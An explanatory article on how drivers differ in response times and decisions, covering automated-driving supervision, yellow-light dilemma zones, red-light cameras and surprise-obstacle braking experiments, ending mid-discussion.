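# How drivers differ in safety-critical decisions, and what this means for human oversight of automated driving

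## What it means for drivers to differ, and how a difference becomes a crash

When drivers meet the same hazard, some brake, some steer round it, some act too late and some do not act at all. Road engineers have long been interested in these differences because a junction or a bend has to work for slow and tired drivers as well as for quick ones. Carmakers and regulators have a newer interest in them, because many cars can now steer and control their own speed while a person supervises. The safety of these cars depends partly on how that person responds when the car makes a mistake.

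### Three sources of variation

Two responses can differ because of the driver, the occasion or the situation. Between-driver variation means lasting differences in how people respond to the same kind of situation. Within-driver variation means differences in how one person responds to the same kind of situation on different occasions. Situational variation comes from the situation itself, such as how fast a car is closing on an obstacle or how poor the visibility is.

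The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), an American handbook for traffic-safety practitioners, lists factors that can lengthen a driver's perception-response time, which is the time from when a hazard becomes visible to when the driver starts braking or steering. These factors include old age, fatigue, talking on a phone, headlight glare and driving on a rural road at night. Age is a source of between-driver variation because an older driver is older on every trip. Fatigue and phone calls are temporary, so they mostly produce within-driver variation, although some people are tired or on the phone much more often than others. Glare and darkness are situational factors.

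The situation can matter more than the driver's state. *When Context Dominates* (2026) measured how long people took to resume control from an automated car (a takeover). The duration varied with the type of event on the road, but holding a conversation or doing a memory exercise beforehand made no significant difference.

The situation can also change how consistently a person drives. *Intraindividual Variability in Driving Simulator Parameters of Healthy Drivers of Different Ages*, by Economou, Beratis and colleagues, reports a study in which 72 people drove a simulated rural road in moderate and heavy traffic. In heavy traffic, each driver's distance to the car ahead varied more, relative to its average, while their position in the lane varied less. The researchers had expected older drivers to be less consistent than younger ones but found no such effect on this relative measure.

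To find out how much of a spread is lasting, a researcher has to observe each person several times. The usual summary is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between people:

share between drivers = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between the drivers' own averages, and σ_w² is the variance of one driver's responses around that driver's average. In *Steering through Time*, Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues (2026) computed the between-person share of the variance for volunteers followed for a week before a simulator session. It was 0.82 for heart-rate variability during sleep, 0.39 for self-reported stress and 0.15 for self-reported sleep quality. Reported sleep quality therefore varied far more from night to night than from person to person. If bad sleep slows a driver's responses, it will slow many drivers on some days rather than a few drivers every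 day.

Stable differences between drivers can account for a larger share of the variation in driving itself. The experiment in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) used four simulator drives that varied in road layout and the proportion of automated trucks. Stable differences between drivers accounted for 52–61% of the variance in the main driving measures, and the experimental conditions accounted for 2–10%. The remainder, roughly 30–45%, was variation within drivers. These drivers were following other vehicles, though, and none faced an emergency. The shares also depend on how strongly the experimenters vary the situation. The proportion of automated trucks changed which vehicles were in view, so it explained more of the variance in how much drivers looked at trucks (30%) than differences between drivers did (19%).

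This method works poorly for sudden hazards, because it is hard to surprise the same person twice. In *Evaluation of Driver's Reaction Time Measured in Driving Simulator*, a virtual animal ran out from behind a tree in front of 30 drivers who did not expect it. As they drove on, they expected another obstacle and kept checking the edge of the road, so the second measurement recorded the reactions of forewarned drivers.

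A little algebra shows what an experimenter loses by stopping after one surprise. Write the response time of driver *i* on occasion *j* as

t_ij = m + b_i + w_ij

where *m* is the average for the situation, b_i is the driver's lasting deviation from it and w_ij is the deviation on that occasion. With one surprise per person, the experimenter sees only the sum of b_i and w_i1. Suppose the times have a standard deviation of half a second. Drivers who differ permanently by that amount and never vary would produce this spread, and so would identical drivers who each have good and bad moments. Two comparable surprises per driver would settle the matter: if the occasional deviations are independent, the covariance between the first and second times equals σ_b². But the second surprise is rarely comparable. Hakiminejad and colleagues gave their participants repeated takeovers, and the unexpected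 pedestrian always came before the crash scene, so a difference between those two events may partly reflect practice.

### When a slow response becomes a collision

A driver can be slow and still be safe if there is enough road. For a car that brakes in a straight line towards a stationary obstacle, a collision follows when the distance needed exceeds the distance available:

v·t + v²/(2a) > d

In this condition, *v* is the speed, *t* the perception-response time, *a* the deceleration under braking, and *d* the distance to the obstacle when it becomes visible. The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and the second is the distance it covers while braking.

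A car travelling at 70 km/h (19.4 m/s) and braking at 7 m/s² needs 27 m to stop. If an obstacle is 60 m ahead, the driver has the remaining 33 m, or 1.7 s, to notice it, recognise it as a hazard, decide what to do and move a foot to the pedal.

| Response time | Distance needed to stop | Outcome at 60 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 46 m | stops |
| 1.5 s | 56 m | stops, 4 m short of the obstacle |
| 2.0 s | 66 m | hits it at about 33 km/h |
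| 2.5 s | 76 m | hits it at about 53 km/h |
| no response | – | hits it at 70 km/h |

One driver stops in time, while another who responds half a second later crashes at 33 km/h. All the response times in the table are within the usual range that the National Academies give, roughly 0.5 to 2.5 s.

Drivers also differ in how hard they brake, and 7 m/s² is hard braking. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of drivers on real roads taking over from systems that steer and control speed. When the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead, the median peak deceleration was 3.3 m/s², and only 17% of the peaks exceeded 5 m/s². Many of those drivers may not have needed to brake harder. But in the example above, a driver who responds in 1.5 s and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 67 m to stop and hits the obstacle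 at about 30 km/h, nearly as fast as the driver who responded half a second later and braked at 7 m/s².

The danger can continue after the driver acts. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than it had in the five seconds before.

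The same response time can be harmless in another situation. If the obstacle is a car moving steadily at 50 km/h, the driver only has to shed the 20 km/h difference in speed. A driver who takes 2.0 s to respond and brakes at 7 m/s² needs a gap of only about 13 m. Slow drivers therefore can't be identified from a record of crashes and escapes alone, because some of them had room to spare when they met their hazard.

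For a given hazard, the number of crashes depends on how many drivers take longer than the critical time to respond, here 1.7 s, so a group with a faster mean response can still have more crashes. Suppose everyone in one group responds in 1.6 s. They all stop with about two metres left. In another group, four out of five drivers respond in 1.2 s and the other takes 2.2 s. This group has a faster mean, 1.4 s, but one in five of its drivers crashes, at about 42 km/h.

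Mean takeover times range from 0.69 s to 19.79 s across the studies in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), but even a mean from exactly the right conditions would not show whether a particular driver has enough time to take over. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), whose model predicts mean times, acknowledges that collisions usually depend on the individual's time instead, and gives the example of a driver who has fallen asleep.

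### What the human has to do at Levels 2, 3 and 4

What a person must respond to, and how much warning they get, depends on the level of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, defines these levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself wherever a typical human driver could).

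At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed but recognises only some hazards on the road. The driver has to watch for the rest and be ready to correct the car at any moment. A person with this duty is called a supervising driver. The car may fail without warning, so the supervising driver has to detect the hazard and also notice that the car is not dealing with it.

At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does all of the driving under set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The person may look away but must stay able to respond to a takeover request, the car's signal to resume control. SAE International also expects the person to notice some failures without a signal, such as a tyre blow-out, which pulls the car to one side. The time budget is the time from the takeover request until the car would crash or reach a system limit if nobody acted. It limits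 the driver much as the 60 m did in the braking example.

A Level 4 car does not need a person to take over within its set conditions. If something fails, it brings itself to a safe state, for instance by stopping at the roadside, and the person inside is a passenger. People may still help from a distance. For example, a remote assistant can tell a car that has stopped in front of an empty bag that it may drive over the bag, but the car still does the driving. During road tests of an unfinished system, developers often keep a safety driver at the wheel, whose task is similar to that of the supervising driver at Level 2.

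These levels describe the role the design gives the human, whether or not the human performs it. In SAE International's terms, a driver who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still the driver.

### Failures that the supervisor misses

The simplest model of human oversight multiplies two quantities:

crash rate = rate of dangerous automation failures × miss rate

The miss rate is the share of dangerous failures that the supervisor does not correct in time. If a car fails dangerously once in 10,000 km and its supervisor misses a quarter of the failures, the model predicts one crash per 40,000 km. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) centres its safety argument for test programmes on how the failure rate and the miss rate interact. A developer has to account for which failures to expect and how well supervisors cope with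 failures of that kind and frequency.

The failure rate and the miss rate are unlikely to be independent, because a supervisor who rarely sees a failure has less reason to stay alert. If engineers halve the failure rate to one in 20,000 km but the miss rate rises from 25% to 60%, the car crashes once in about 33,000 km, more often than before. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a low failure rate alone cannot establish that a supervised car is safe.

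An average miss rate also doesn't show whether some drivers are consistently worse than others or every driver misses failures occasionally. Two groups of 100 supervising drivers could both have a miss rate of 25%. In the uniform group, every driver has a 25% chance of missing any given failure, while in the divided group, 25 drivers miss every failure and 75 miss none. If each driver faces one failure, both groups produce about 25 misses, so an experiment with one failure per driver cannot tell them apart. A second failure would reveal the difference, because about a quarter of the drivers who missed the first would miss again in the uniform group, compared with all of them in the divided group.

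If everyone who missed the first failure is removed, the miss rate falls to zero in the divided group but stays at 25% in the uniform group, because the drivers removed from the uniform group were no worse than those who stayed. A second warning would instead help the uniform group, cutting its miss rate to about 6% if each warning gave drivers an independent chance to respond. It would change nothing in the divided group, since the drivers who need it never respond.

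Real drivers probably fall somewhere between these extremes, where screening has to remove many drivers to reduce misses modestly. Suppose half of the drivers miss 10% of failures and the other half miss 40%, which again averages 25%. Giving each driver one test failure and dismissing those who miss it removes a quarter of the drivers but lowers the miss rate only to 22%. Requiring four correct responses in a row lowers it to 15% but removes about 61% of the drivers. Even the 15% is optimistic, because it assumes that the fourth test still surprises them.

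The multiplication leaves out a cost. A supervisor can also intervene when the car was doing nothing wrong, and a sudden brake or swerve can cause a crash of its own. A fuller model adds a term:

crash rate = (dangerous failures × miss rate) + (unneeded interventions × share of them that cause a crash)

Suppose a car has 100 dangerous failures per million kilometres, again an invented figure. A calm supervisor who misses 25% of them and never intervenes unnecessarily has 25 crashes. A nervous supervisor misses only 10%, which causes 10 crashes, but also intervenes unnecessarily 1,000 times. If 2% of those interventions end in a crash, they add 20 more, so the nervous supervisor has 30 crashes in total despite missing fewer failures.

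Evasive manoeuvres can themselves cause crashes. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a driver in Philadelphia who swerved clear of two stopped cars, then lost control and struck the roadside barriers. That driver had good reason to swerve, but a supervisor who swerves for a shadow can lose control in the same way, and would still score well on a screening test that counts only missed failures.

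## Yellow lights: drivers at the same distance decide differently

When a traffic light turns yellow, an approaching driver has to stop or drive on, and at many distances either choice is defensible. Two drivers at the same distance can therefore choose differently without either being slow or inattentive. *Predicting Driver Behavior during the Yellow Interval Using Video Surveillance* explains that an abrupt stop close to the junction can cause a rear-end crash, while a driver who goes on from too far away may run the red light and hit a car from the side street at a right angle.

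### The dilemma zone

Sometimes neither choice works. Gazis, Herman and Maradudin (1960), in *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow*, asked whether a badly timed yellow could trap a driver who was obeying the speed limit. They compared two distances from the junction. One is the distance needed to stop, x_c = v·t + v²/(2a), as in the braking example earlier, except that *a* is now the hardest braking that is still safe and comfortable. The other is the greatest distance from which the car can clear the junction before red without accelerating:

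x_0 = v·Y − (w + L)

Here *Y* is the duration of the yellow light, *w* the width of the junction and *L* the length of the car. A driver nearer than x_c cannot stop comfortably, and a driver farther away than x_0 cannot get through in time. If x_0 is smaller than x_c, drivers between the two distances can do neither and are in the dilemma zone. If x_0 is larger, they can do either and are in the option zone.

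Suppose a car is travelling at 72 km/h (20 m/s) and its driver responds in 1 s. The yellow lasts 4 s, and the combined length of the junction and the car is 24 m. The car covers 80 m during the yellow, so it can clear the junction before red if it is at most 56 m away when the yellow starts. Some jurisdictions only require the car to enter the junction before red, so there it can be up to 80 m away.

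| Hardest braking the driver accepts | Distance needed to stop | Car must clear the junction before red | Car must only enter before red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 87 m | neither choice works at 56–87 m | neither choice works at 80–87 m |
| 4 m/s² | 70 m | neither choice works at 56–70 m | both work at 70–80 m |
| 5 m/s² | 60 m | neither choice works at 56–60 m | both work at 60–80 m |

The same signal can thus put one driver in a dilemma zone and leave another free to stop or go. Under the entry rule, a driver 75 m away who accepts firm braking can do either, while one who brakes gently has to go.

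Engineers can remove the dilemma zone by lengthening the yellow until x_0 equals x_c:

Y = t + v/(2a) + (w + L)/v

This gives 5.5 s under the clearing rule for the gentlest braker in the table. A lorry 15 m longer than the car would need another 0.75 s even if it braked equally well. Gazis and colleagues measured how long real yellow lights lasted and compared the times with their formula. For drivers with the average delay the team had observed (1.14 s) who braked at a third of the acceleration of gravity, the yellow was too short at 14 of 15 approaches. At one approach with a 45 mph limit, it lasted 3.44 s and should have lasted 5.67 s.

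Liu, Herman and Gazis (1996) later confirmed that a yellow light timed by the formula can eliminate the dilemma for a car at the speed limit. But the engineer has to choose one response time and one braking rate for all drivers. American guidelines use 1.0 s and 3.0 m/s², according to *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Yellow Timing at Signalized Intersections* (Rakha, El-Shawarby and Amer, 2011). Rakha and colleagues calculated that current design practice keeps 98% of drivers out of the dilemma zone. Their data came from alert volunteers driving ordinary cars on a dry test track, so the share on a wet road is probably lower.

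### How many drivers stop

The indecision zone runs from the point at which 10% of drivers stop to the point, farther back, at which 90% stop. It describes what drivers do, whereas the dilemma zone depends on what they can do. Engineers usually measure the indecision zone in seconds to the stop line at the car's current speed. American guidelines place it between 2.5 and 5.5 s, which is 50 to 110 m at 72 km/h. A junction can have an indecision zone without a dilemma zone, because drivers can still decide differently when the yellow is long enough to allow both choices.

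Rakha and colleagues recruited 24 drivers for six sessions each on a closed road in Virginia with a working traffic light. In each session, the light turned yellow on 24 approaches and stayed green on 24 others, in random order. The yellow lights produced 3,454 decisions, about 144 per driver. At 72 km/h, half of the drivers stopped when the yellow came on 3.1 s from the stop line, and 90% stopped when it came on 3.6 to 3.8 s away. In an earlier experiment with 60 drivers on the same road, *Characterizing Driver Behavior on Signalized Intersection Approaches* found that 9% stopped when the yellow came on 1.6 s from the line and all of them stopped at 5.5 s.

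At 88 km/h the 50% point was almost unchanged at 3.2 s, but the 90% point rose to between 4.1 and 4.3 s. At the higher speed, drivers were more likely to go on from the same number of seconds away. However, the yellow also lasted 4.5 s at that speed, instead of 4 s. Some drivers may have gone on because they had learned that the yellow was longer, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of speed.

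At 72 km/h, drivers aged 60 and over were significantly more likely than younger drivers to stop if they were only 2.0 to 3.1 s away when the light turned yellow. They also took slightly longer to reach the brake, averaging 0.79 s, compared with 0.70 s for drivers under 40. A driver who stops from a shorter distance and starts braking later has to brake harder, which leaves the driver behind less time to react.

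The evidence on sex is contradictory: men were less likely to stop than women in the 60-driver experiment, but more likely to in the 24-driver experiment. A few drivers with firm habits may have skewed the second result, since that experiment had only 12 men and 12 women. Its statistical model included sex, age, speed, yellow length and time to the stop line, but had no term for the individual driver. It therefore treated over 3,000 decisions from 24 people as independent, which can make a chance difference between small groups look well established.

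The model reproduced 82% of the decisions used to fit it. The other 18% must depend on something the model left out, such as lasting habits or changes of mind from one approach to the next. *Investigating Personalized Driving Behaviors in Dilemma Zones* (2024) gives direct evidence of habits. One driver seldom stopped when less than 70 m from the stop line, while another was willing to brake at 40 m. But drivers also made different decisions from similar starting positions and speeds, which the researchers suspected was due to unmeasured factors. *VISTA-DZ* (2026), which develops a method for predicting individual drivers' decisions, cites earlier field evidence that stopping thresholds differ between people in ways that groupings such as age cannot explain.

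Braking on public roads also varies widely. Rakha and colleagues review a study of six junctions around Madison, Wisconsin, which recorded 463 cars that were the first to stop and 538 that were the last to go through. The median braking rate was 3.0 m/s², and the middle 70% of drivers braked at between 2.2 and 3.9 m/s². With a response time of 1 s, a driver travelling at 72 km/h needs 111 m to stop at the gentler rate and 71 m at the firmer one. Many of the gentle brakers could presumably have braked harder, so the figures show how hard drivers chose to brake, not the hardest braking they would accept.

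Engineers can misjudge these choices. In a simulator study by the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), about a third of drivers stopped when the light turned yellow, even though they were so close to the junction that the researchers had expected few or none to stop, based on field observations.

On the Virginia track, 19 of the 1,312 cars that went on (1.4%) ran the red light, crossing the stop line after the yellow had ended. Their drivers mostly kept their speed instead of accelerating, which suggested to the researchers that the drivers had misjudged the distance and had not meant to break the law. Deliberate violations were unlikely in any case, because an experimenter sat in the car and there was always traffic on the side street. But entering legally did not guarantee a safe crossing. Another 562 cars were inside the 30 m wide junction when the light turned red, and 73 would still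 have been there a second later, when the side street might get its green.

### When the leader stops and the follower goes

Suppose two cars approach a yellow light close together, and each driver stops with probability *p*, independently of the other. The leader stops and the follower decides to go with probability

p(1 − p)

The chance of such a conflict is 9% if *p* is 10% or 90% and peaks at 25% if *p* is 50%, so these conflicts are most likely in the middle of the indecision zone. As with missed failures, a simple count cannot show whether drivers differ from one another or each driver varies from one occasion to the next. For a randomly matched pair, the chance of a conflict is 25% whether half of all drivers always stop or every driver stops half of the time.

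The follower is farther from the junction than the leader and so more likely to stop, which means that *p* differs between them. If the leader stops with probability p₁ and the follower with probability p₂, the chance of a conflict is p₁(1 − p₂). The next table shows how quickly that chance falls as the follower drops back, assuming that the stopping probability rises along an S-shaped logistic curve. One column uses a curve fitted to the Virginia drivers at 72 km/h (50% at 3.1 s, 90% at 3.7 s), and the other uses a curve fitted to the guideline zone (10% at 2.5 s, 90% at 5.5 s).

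| Follower's distance behind the leader | Highest chance of conflict, Virginia drivers | Highest chance of conflict, guideline zone |
|---|---|---|
| none (the simple formula) | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 s | 8% | 17% |
| 1 s | 2% | 11% |
| 2 s | under 1% | 4% |

A wide indecision zone is therefore more dangerous than a narrow one at any realistic following distance. Tailgating makes a conflict more likely and leaves less time to resolve it.

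Even so, most conflicts end without a crash, because a follower who meant to go can still stop after seeing the leader's brake lights. If both cars start at the same speed and brake equally hard, the follower avoids a collision by responding within the time gap between the cars. A follower who brakes less hard than the leader has less time to respond. If the leader brakes at 5 m/s² and the follower at 4 m/s², both from 72 km/h, the follower needs 10 m more to stop, a distance the car covers in half a second at that speed. A follower 1.5 s behind therefore has 1.0 s to respond. The median response time to the yellow light in the Madison study was also 1.0 s, and 15% of drivers took longer than 1.6 s. Drivers may respond faster to brake lights directly ahead, but a follower who is watching the signal and has already decided to go may be slower.

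The data of Rakha and colleagues show a hint of such a delay. In some sessions the volunteers followed another car, which always went through the yellow. At 88 km/h, those who stopped anyway took 0.78 s to brake on average, compared with 0.74 s for drivers on their own. The researchers suggest that the volunteers had first been inclined to follow the car through and needed time to change their minds. The gap was small and did not appear at 72 km/h. Because the lead car never stopped, the experiment could not measure how a driver who intends to go through responds to the brake lights of the car ahead.

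Drivers may also take account of the car behind them. At 88 km/h, the volunteers were slightly more likely to keep going when another car was following. This would prevent some rear-end crashes, but a driver who keeps going to avoid being hit from behind may enter the junction late.

### Changing the yellow or the green

A longer yellow reduces red-light running. Rakha and colleagues describe a trial at two junctions in Philadelphia where adding one second to the yellow cut violations by 21–63%, and cameras then cut them by a further 87–100%. These are reductions in violations, which lead to right-angle crashes only when they coincide with traffic from the side street.

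A longer yellow may do less to prevent rear-end crashes, because it turns a dilemma zone into an option zone. Some countries flash the green light before the yellow, which has much the same effect as a longer yellow. Research reviewed in *Empirical Analysis and Modeling of Stop-Line Crossing Time and Speed* found that flashing green shrinks the dilemma zone but enlarges both the option zone and the indecision zone. It also leads to many more cautious stops and slightly more aggressive passes. By the calculation above, more pairs of drivers should then disagree about whether to stop. But the same research found less extreme braking and acceleration, so each disagreement may be easier to resolve.

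Dilemma-zone protection instead extends the green light. Sensors upstream detect approaching cars, and the signal stays green until nobody is in the zone where some drivers would stop and others would go. This protection is needed most on fast roads. The *Dilemma Zone Warning System Final Report* (2022), prepared for Maryland, covers rural junctions, most of which have speed limits above 50 mph. The green has a maximum length because traffic on the side street cannot wait forever. According to *Driver Behavior During Yellow Change Interval*, the green ends at that maximum however many cars are in the zone. The protection is therefore likely to fail when traffic is heavy and drivers have others close behind them.

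One American system, the Detection-Control System, reduces this problem. It measures each vehicle's speed about 300 m before the junction and predicts when the vehicle will be in the zone between 5.5 and 2.5 s away. If the zone has not emptied after a set time, the system allows the green to end with one car in it, but not a truck. The car's driver may still run the red light, but there is no driver close behind who might decide differently.

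### Red-light cameras

Red-light cameras give every driver a reason to stop, including drivers who would have been better off continuing. They should therefore reduce right-angle crashes but may increase rear-end crashes.

The model for two drivers suggests why the increase does not always occur. If a camera raises the probability of stopping from 20% to 40% at some distance, the chance of a conflict there rises from 16% to 24%. Farther from the junction, where the probability might rise from 60% to 80%, the chance falls from 24% to 16%. Drivers therefore disagree most at a point closer to the junction, where stopping takes harder braking. If the point at which half the drivers stop moves from 3.1 to 2.6 s before the line, a driver travelling at 72 km/h, with the Virginia drivers' average response time of 0.73 s, must brake at 5.3 rather than 4.2 m/s² to stop at the line.

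Crash records mostly show the expected trade-off. *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes* (Cohn, Kakar and colleagues, 2020) pooled the results of 38 studies that compared places with and without cameras. Right-angle crashes fell by 24%, rear-end crashes rose by 19%, and crashes with injuries fell by 20%. However, most of the studies used methods with a risk of bias, and those with better controls found no statistically significant fall in right-angle crashes. Cities also tend to put cameras where crashes have recently been frequent, and some of those junctions would have improved without a camera. Studies that allowed for this reported smaller falls in right-angle crashes with injuries.

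Researchers disagree about whether red light cameras reduce the total number of crashes. CrimeSolutions, a US government database of programme evaluations, reports that Cohn and colleagues found no significant effect on total crashes across 20 studies. *Recent Evidence on Red Light Camera Safety Effects* (Goldenbeld et al., 2019) reviewed 18 newer studies and estimated a 12% decrease, with the same shift from right-angle to rear-end crashes.

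In *Criminal Deterrence When There Are Offsetting Risks*, Gallagher and Fisher (2020) analysed 12 years of police accident data from Houston, where voters ended the city's red-light camera programme in a referendum. They found that the cameras had changed the mix of accidents, but found no evidence that the cameras had reduced the number of accidents or injuries. Although it covers only one city, the end of the programme is a useful test because its timing was decided by a vote rather than by a run of good or bad years at particular junctions.

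Differences between junctions could explain part of the disagreement. If the pooled percentages applied everywhere, a camera would prevent about 2.7 crashes a year at a junction with 15 right-angle and 5 rear-end crashes a year, but add about 1.7 at one with 5 right-angle and 15 rear-end crashes. The two effects would cancel out at roughly five rear-end crashes for every four right-angle ones. This is consistent with Gallagher's caveat, in an American Economic Association article, that cameras could still be worthwhile at junctions where side-on collisions are frequent year after year.

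Counting total crashes also gives a dented bumper the same weight as a side impact at speed. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Safety Evaluation of Red-Light Cameras* (2005) examined 132 camera sites in seven American jurisdictions and again found fewer right-angle and more rear-end crashes. After assigning a cost to each type of crash, it found that the cameras saved about $39,000 per site per year on balance, or $50,000 if crashes with only property damage were left out. A city could therefore gain from a camera that leaves the number of crashes unchanged, provided the new rear-end crashes are mild enough. They do not seem to have been mild enough in Houston, where injuries did not fall either. Gallagher would rather change the junction, for instance by building a roundabout.

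## A sudden obstacle: how long drivers take to brake

Drivers approaching a traffic light know that it may turn yellow, but few expect a block of foam beyond the crest of a hill. To measure perception-response times to a surprising hazard, researchers have to hide the purpose of the experiment, and they can usually surprise each driver only once. The results show how much drivers differ on one occasion, but not whether the same drivers would be slow every time. Accident investigators sometimes speak of "the 95th percentile driver" as if each person had a fixed place in the ranking.

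### One surprise per driver

Paul Olson and Michael Sivak ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 1986. Marc Green, who writes on human factors in road accidents, describes their method in *Let's Get Real About Perception-Response Time*. Olson and Sivak told 64 drivers only that the study was about driver behaviour. Each drove along a quiet rural road in daylight at 43–50 km/h, with an experimenter in the back seat. After 10 to 15 minutes, the driver climbed a hill and saw a block of foam in the lane about 46 m ahead, or 3.3 to 3.8 s away.

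The median driver took about 1.1 s to brake. One driver in twenty took less than 0.8 s, and one in twenty took more than about 1.6 s. Olson and Sivak wanted to time each driver from when they saw the block, which may be later than when it came into view. They therefore had each driver repeat the route and point out where they had first seen it. Drivers already knew about the block when they identified this starting point, so it no longer surprised them.

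Other experiments with unexpected objects found similar average braking times, but the slowest drivers took longer. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* reports four braking studies on closed and open roads, with a mean of about 1.1 s and a 95th percentile of 2.0 s. In an experiment described in the Federal Highway Administration's *Older Driver Perception-Reaction Time for Intersection Sight Distance and Object Detection*, a crash barrel suddenly rolled towards the road. The 56 drivers whose braking times were recorded all braked within the 2.5 s that American road designers assume.

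In *Driver reaction times to familiar but unexpected events*, Coley, Wesley and colleagues (2008) analysed trials in a driving simulator at TRL, a British transport research organisation. In one trial, 24 people each drove about 12 miles along a motorway before the car ahead drifted off the road and hit the support of an overhead gantry. One end of the gantry then fell, 150 or 200 m in front of the driver. Drivers had room to stop or to pass safely underneath. Among the 19 who braked, the median time from the impact to braking was 1.35 s. Some drivers may have begun to respond earlier, when the car ahead left the road.

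In another TRL trial, 26 men drove round a gentle bend on a rural road and came upon an unlit black car standing against the kerb. They could see it from 203 m away and took a median of 3.35 s to brake.

| Hazard | Median | 85th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foam block beyond a hill crest | 1.1 s | 1.3 s | 1.6 s |
| Falling gantry | 1.35 s | 1.84 s | about 2.4 s |
| Parked car 203 m ahead | 3.35 s | 4.79 s | about 5.8 s |

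The last two 95th percentiles come from the individual times that Coley and colleagues list. Because there were so few drivers, these percentiles depend on the slowest two or three.

Most of the men in the third row had no reason to brake at once, because at 60 mph the car was more than seven seconds away and the oncoming lane was empty. Their delay did not come from being slow to see it. Green makes the same point with a driver who sees a tollbooth a mile ahead. The driver knows roughly how much road it takes to stop and waits until then to brake, so the delay reflects when the driver chose to brake rather than how quickly they could react.

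Some of these plans left little room for error. One man was travelling at 83 mph and first braked 27 m from the parked car, when he would have needed about 100 m to stop. He steered round it. If a vehicle had been coming the other way, he would probably have had a serious crash. A driver who braked at 100 m from a lower speed could have waited behind the parked car.

### Braking, steering, both or neither

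Braking times can be measured only for drivers who brake, but the individual records from the two TRL trials show what every driver did. In the gantry trial, a driver counts as steering if the car moved at least a metre sideways.

| Response | Falling gantry | Parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Braked only | 8 | 1 |
| Braked and steered | 11 | 22 |
| Steered only | 4 | 3 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 |

Six of the eight drivers who only braked for the gantry stopped before reaching it, compared with three of the eleven who braked and steered. The one driver who neither braked nor steered eased off the accelerator slightly, then sped up and drove under the gantry. An average braking time for this trial leaves out the five of the 24 drivers who did not brake, although four of them responded by steering.

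Green's *Driver Reaction Time* says that drivers start steering 0.15 to 0.3 s sooner than braking because their hands are already on the wheel, whereas the foot has to move between pedals. The quickest driver to steer away from the gantry did so after 0.46 s, and nobody braked in under 1.15 s. But the median was 1.34 s for drivers who steered first and 1.23 s for those who braked first, so steering first did not reliably save time.

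Choosing a response can take time. In laboratory tasks, the decision time rises with the number of possible responses, *n*, as b·log₂(n + 1), where *b* is an estimated constant. Going from one possible response to three therefore doubles the decision time. On the road, the delay may be much longer if every option is bad. Green gives the example of a lorry reversing across the whole road, with a ditch on one side and oncoming traffic on the other. Drivers in this position tend to hesitate, and some hit the lorry without having done anything. An investigator may then wrongly conclude that the driver was asleep.

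### Expectancy, age and sex

In 2000, Green reviewed the research on braking times and grouped the results by how strongly the driver expected to have to brake. He estimated that drivers take about 0.7 s if they are ready for the hazard, 1.25 s for a common signal such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and 1.5 s for a surprise such as a pedestrian crossing from the side. He found the evidence on age unclear and thought women were probably slightly slower than men.

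Olson tested both drivers who knew about his foam obstacle and drivers who did not. In the figures Coley and colleagues quote, knowing about it cut the 85th percentile response time from 1.3 to 0.93 s and the 95th from 1.6 to 1.13 s. Men and women differed less in a TRL trial where drivers flashed their headlights at a red bar, with men averaging 0.99 s and women 1.07 s. In Olson and Sivak's experiment, the 49 drivers aged 18–40 and the 15 aged 50–84 did not differ in response time. The age groups in the Federal Highway Administration's barrel experiment did not differ at the 50th or 85th percentile either, although most of the fastest times came from younger drivers.

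Those experiments may have been too easy to reveal an effect of age. The foam block appeared in daylight, straight ahead, and drivers had little to decide. Olson and Sivak's older group also included people of 50, and Green suspects that its members were healthier than average. In a simulator study of junctions by Edwards and colleagues (2003), reviewed by Coley and colleagues, drivers aged 65–83 were 0.36 to 0.78 s slower than drivers aged 19–22 in all four events. When another vehicle ran a red light, 33% of the older drivers and 8% of the younger ones did not even release the accelerator. The effect of age in that study is about as large as the effect of expecting the foam block. Green's ranking of expectancy above age therefore holds for simple hazards, but age can matter more for complex ones.

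Green's summary figures have also met criticism. Summala (2000) objected that drivers can respond to a complete surprise within a second if the situation is urgent enough, as *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) recounts. A TRL trial seems to support him. The first time pedestrians or cars emerged from the side, the median driver braked after 0.81 s and the 85th percentile was 1.02 s, well below Green's 1.5 s. However, drivers could see some of these hazards approaching over low walls, and the analysts discarded runs in which the driver seemed too slow, so the results leave out the kind of responses that cause crashes.

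More elaborate formulas have not solved the problem. Jeffrey Muttart derived equations that predict response time from features of the scene, such as the number of things competing for the driver's attention. Coley and colleagues used them to predict response times for the same emerging pedestrians and cars, and got a range of 1.28 to 2.62 s, entirely above the middle 70% of the measured times. With some inputs, Muttart's equation for following another car gave a response time of −0.7 s, which would mean that the driver responded before the hazard.

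Green now warns, before giving his own figures, that no standard response time can exist. He also expects response times to vary more among real drivers than among volunteers, who have been driving for only a few minutes and know someone is watching.

### Looming: what drivers respond to in real emergencies

In the braking example earlier, a driver who saw an obstacle 60 m ahead had 1.7 s to respond. Four of the 19 drivers who braked for the gantry took longer than that. They might have responded to the obstacle sooner and avoided hitting it, because it would have been much closer than the gantry. A response time measured in one situation applies to another only if it depends on the driver rather than the situation.

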